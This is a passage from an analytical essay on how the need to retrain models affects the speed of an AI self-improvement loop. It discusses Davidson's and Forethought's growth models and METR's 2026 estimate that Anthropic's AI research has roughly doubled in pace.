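of what it would be with continuous updates. Once the loop is under way, training every model from scratch would therefore make it take a third to a half longer. That is a substantial cost, but much smaller than the uncertainty about N.

This estimate holds only while runs keep getting shorter. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the duration of each generation as the key quantity. If the first generation takes 100 days and every later one takes a fraction c of the time of the one before, then all of them together take

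100 / (1 − c) days

The total time is 200 days when c is 0.5 and 1,000 days when c is 0.9. If generations can't get any shorter, c is 1 and the total has no limit. Each generation could still be much better than the last, but growth would be exponential, at a rate that no longer rises. Forethought expects faster-than-exponential progress to end at about this point, which makes a mathematical infinity less likely.

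### How well the assumptions hold

Some steps in a training run have to happen in sequence, so reducing the run's total compute isn't enough to shorten it. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow the loop much more if developers can't do enough of the work in parallel.

How soon a minimum run length matters depends on N. With N = 5, the length of a training run halves every six doublings of software, so shortening it from 100 days to about three takes 30 doublings, a billionfold improvement. With N = 1, it takes only 10 doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement. A minimum of a few days would cut short an extreme explosion but hardly affect a gradual one. But if post-training and safety tests took a fixed three weeks, the limit would apply after about 13 doublings even with N = 5.

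The N + 1 rule also treats research and training as steps that happen one after the other. Davidson points out that they overlap in practice. If research for a new model takes 12 months and training takes three, the cycle lasts 15 months with no overlap and 12 with complete overlap. However, when the steps overlap, discoveries made during a training run may have to wait for the next one.

In early 2025, Davidson could compare a three-month training run with a gap of one to two years between frontier models. That gap has shrunk a lot. Between April and November 2026, OpenAI's releases with lower pretraining loss came two or three months apart, so a three-month run is now at least as long as the gap. To keep up such a schedule, developers have to overlap their runs, shorten them or reuse old weights.

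Both calculations of the retraining delay leave out improvements that a finished model can use immediately, such as prompts, tools, quantization and perhaps some fine-tuning. Davidson's version without retraining describes these better. A real loop would combine improvements that need retraining with improvements that don't. Ivanov estimated that about half of the recent improvement in open-weight models came without any fall in base-model loss. If half the gains in a self-improvement loop could bypass pretraining, the delay should be smaller than the spreadsheet's threefold figure. But according to the August paper, post-training may have sharply diminishing returns on a fixed base model, so bypassing pretraining may help most in the first months.

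### Retraining in later growth models

Forethought's August 2025 paper includes retraining in a larger simulation, which starts when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, the pace rises or falls depending on r, which shrinks as software approaches its limit. That limit is somewhere between a million and 10^16 times the starting efficiency, so nothing in the model goes to infinity.

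The table gives the estimated chance of squeezing several years of AI progress, at recent rates, into a short period.

| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within a year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within a year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% |

Surprisingly, retraining seems to make very fast progress slightly more likely. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. But the paper's rule also lets training runs get longer when progress slows. Developers can then put the efficiency gains they were using to shorten runs into better models, so progress slows less. Progress slows from the start in many of the simulations, and eventually in all of them.

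The effect is also small because most of the simulations accelerate only gently, if at all. With the median r of 1.2 and p = 0.3, N is 20, and raising it to 21 makes only a 5% difference. The paper may still underestimate how much progress is given up to shorten training runs. It measures software by the research labour it provides, and it estimates that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings on that measure. A developer who uses the efficiency gain to halve a run gives up both of those doublings, so an N of 5 should arguably rise to 7.

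These results are compatible with the threefold delay in Davidson's spreadsheet. The August paper includes training time in its estimate of the initial speed-up, so the comparison tests only how retraining changes the acceleration afterwards. The comparison doesn't cover a developer who suddenly automates research while its training runs still take 100 days.

The estimate of r matters much more than retraining, and it depends heavily on judgement. Its only measured input comes from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, which suggest that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Forethought raises this to 4 to allow for better capabilities and post-training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be designing for ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because the easiest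 discoveries would be gone. Because 1.2 is close to 1, Forethought puts the chance of any acceleration after the initial jump at about 60%.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training data. If every step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, the whole process takes 50% longer, but each step can still be faster than the one before. In one of its examples, an AI invents a replacement for the transformer. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of explanations and programs that people have written. The AI's successor would have no such material on the new design, and a few papers by the inventor wouldn't be enough. The developer would have to generate many examples as well as train the successor, which might otherwise be worse at research on the new design than its predecessor was on the old one.

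The same paper warns that dependence on scale could stop the loop completely. If progress would have been half as fast without growing runs, then r is half as large as the historical data suggest and could easily fall below 1. The August estimate already includes a similar reduction, from 3 to 1.7, so halving 1.2 would count much of the problem twice. Dependence on scale also affects the N + 1 rule. Runs under that rule get shorter because they use less and less compute, so advances that depend on scale would lose some of their value with every halving. This makes retraining and limited compute harder to separate than the models suggest.

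Other critics doubt the loop would last long enough for any of this to matter. According to the August paper, Erdil and Barnett (2025) are sceptical that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so with N = 5 the pace would not double even once before progress ran out, with or without retraining. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* questions the speed-ups in *AI 2027*, which eventually reach a hundredfold, pointing out that they include the time to run experiments and train the models. If every part of the process had to keep up with that pace, a three-month run would have to finish in less than a day.

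The models also have little data behind them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the equations themselves are probably wrong in important ways and calls for targeted experiments. The evidence for increasing returns to AI research is suggestive at best. A comment on the post recommends studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how much data a system needs to learn a new skill and whether it can keep learning while it works. Such continual learning would change the retraining question a great deal, but none of the growth models predicts whether researchers will achieve it.

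### The speed of the loop in late 2026

In November 2026, METR published better evidence on the early stages of the loop in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3x or 3x.

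| Measurement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The lower figure for the whole industry has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the industry-wide figures less reliable than Anthropic's.

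METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean that AI made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors, such as the late adoption of reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects, probably played a large part in the first jump in late 2025.

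This doubling happened even though Anthropic had to train its models. The capability index measures finished models, so its results already reflect the time spent on training. Retraining evidently doesn't prevent a moderate acceleration while people still do much of the research. But the index can't show how Anthropic achieved it. The company could have shortened its pretraining runs, overlapped them, or gained more from post-training existing base models, and each would have different implications for a faster loop.

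The measured pace is also well short of the tenfold software progress with which Davidson's spreadsheet begins. If software had been responsible for half of earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, and compute kept growing as before, then software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If software's share was larger, a smaller speed-up would be enough. Either way, developers would have some warning before reaching the spreadsheet's starting point, unless the remaining automation happened very suddenly. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

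Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

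Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research and development led by Claude has risen even faster, from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 types, and had Claude investigate how staff carried out each type. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but humans were involved in all of it.

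The share of tasks that AI leads doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If AI led a quarter of the work and finished it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, the whole would take three quarters as long, so progress would be only 1.33 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, AI must therefore also be saving a lot of time on tasks that people still lead. This agrees with METR's view, as summarised by Globaia, that most of the gain comes from AI assisting researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Code output can also be a misleading measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

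Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom it describes as the lab's chief, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His remark isn't a measurement, and both accounts may be true. AI's help could have grown quickly in the weeks between them, or it could have kept progress steady while other sources of improvement became harder to find.
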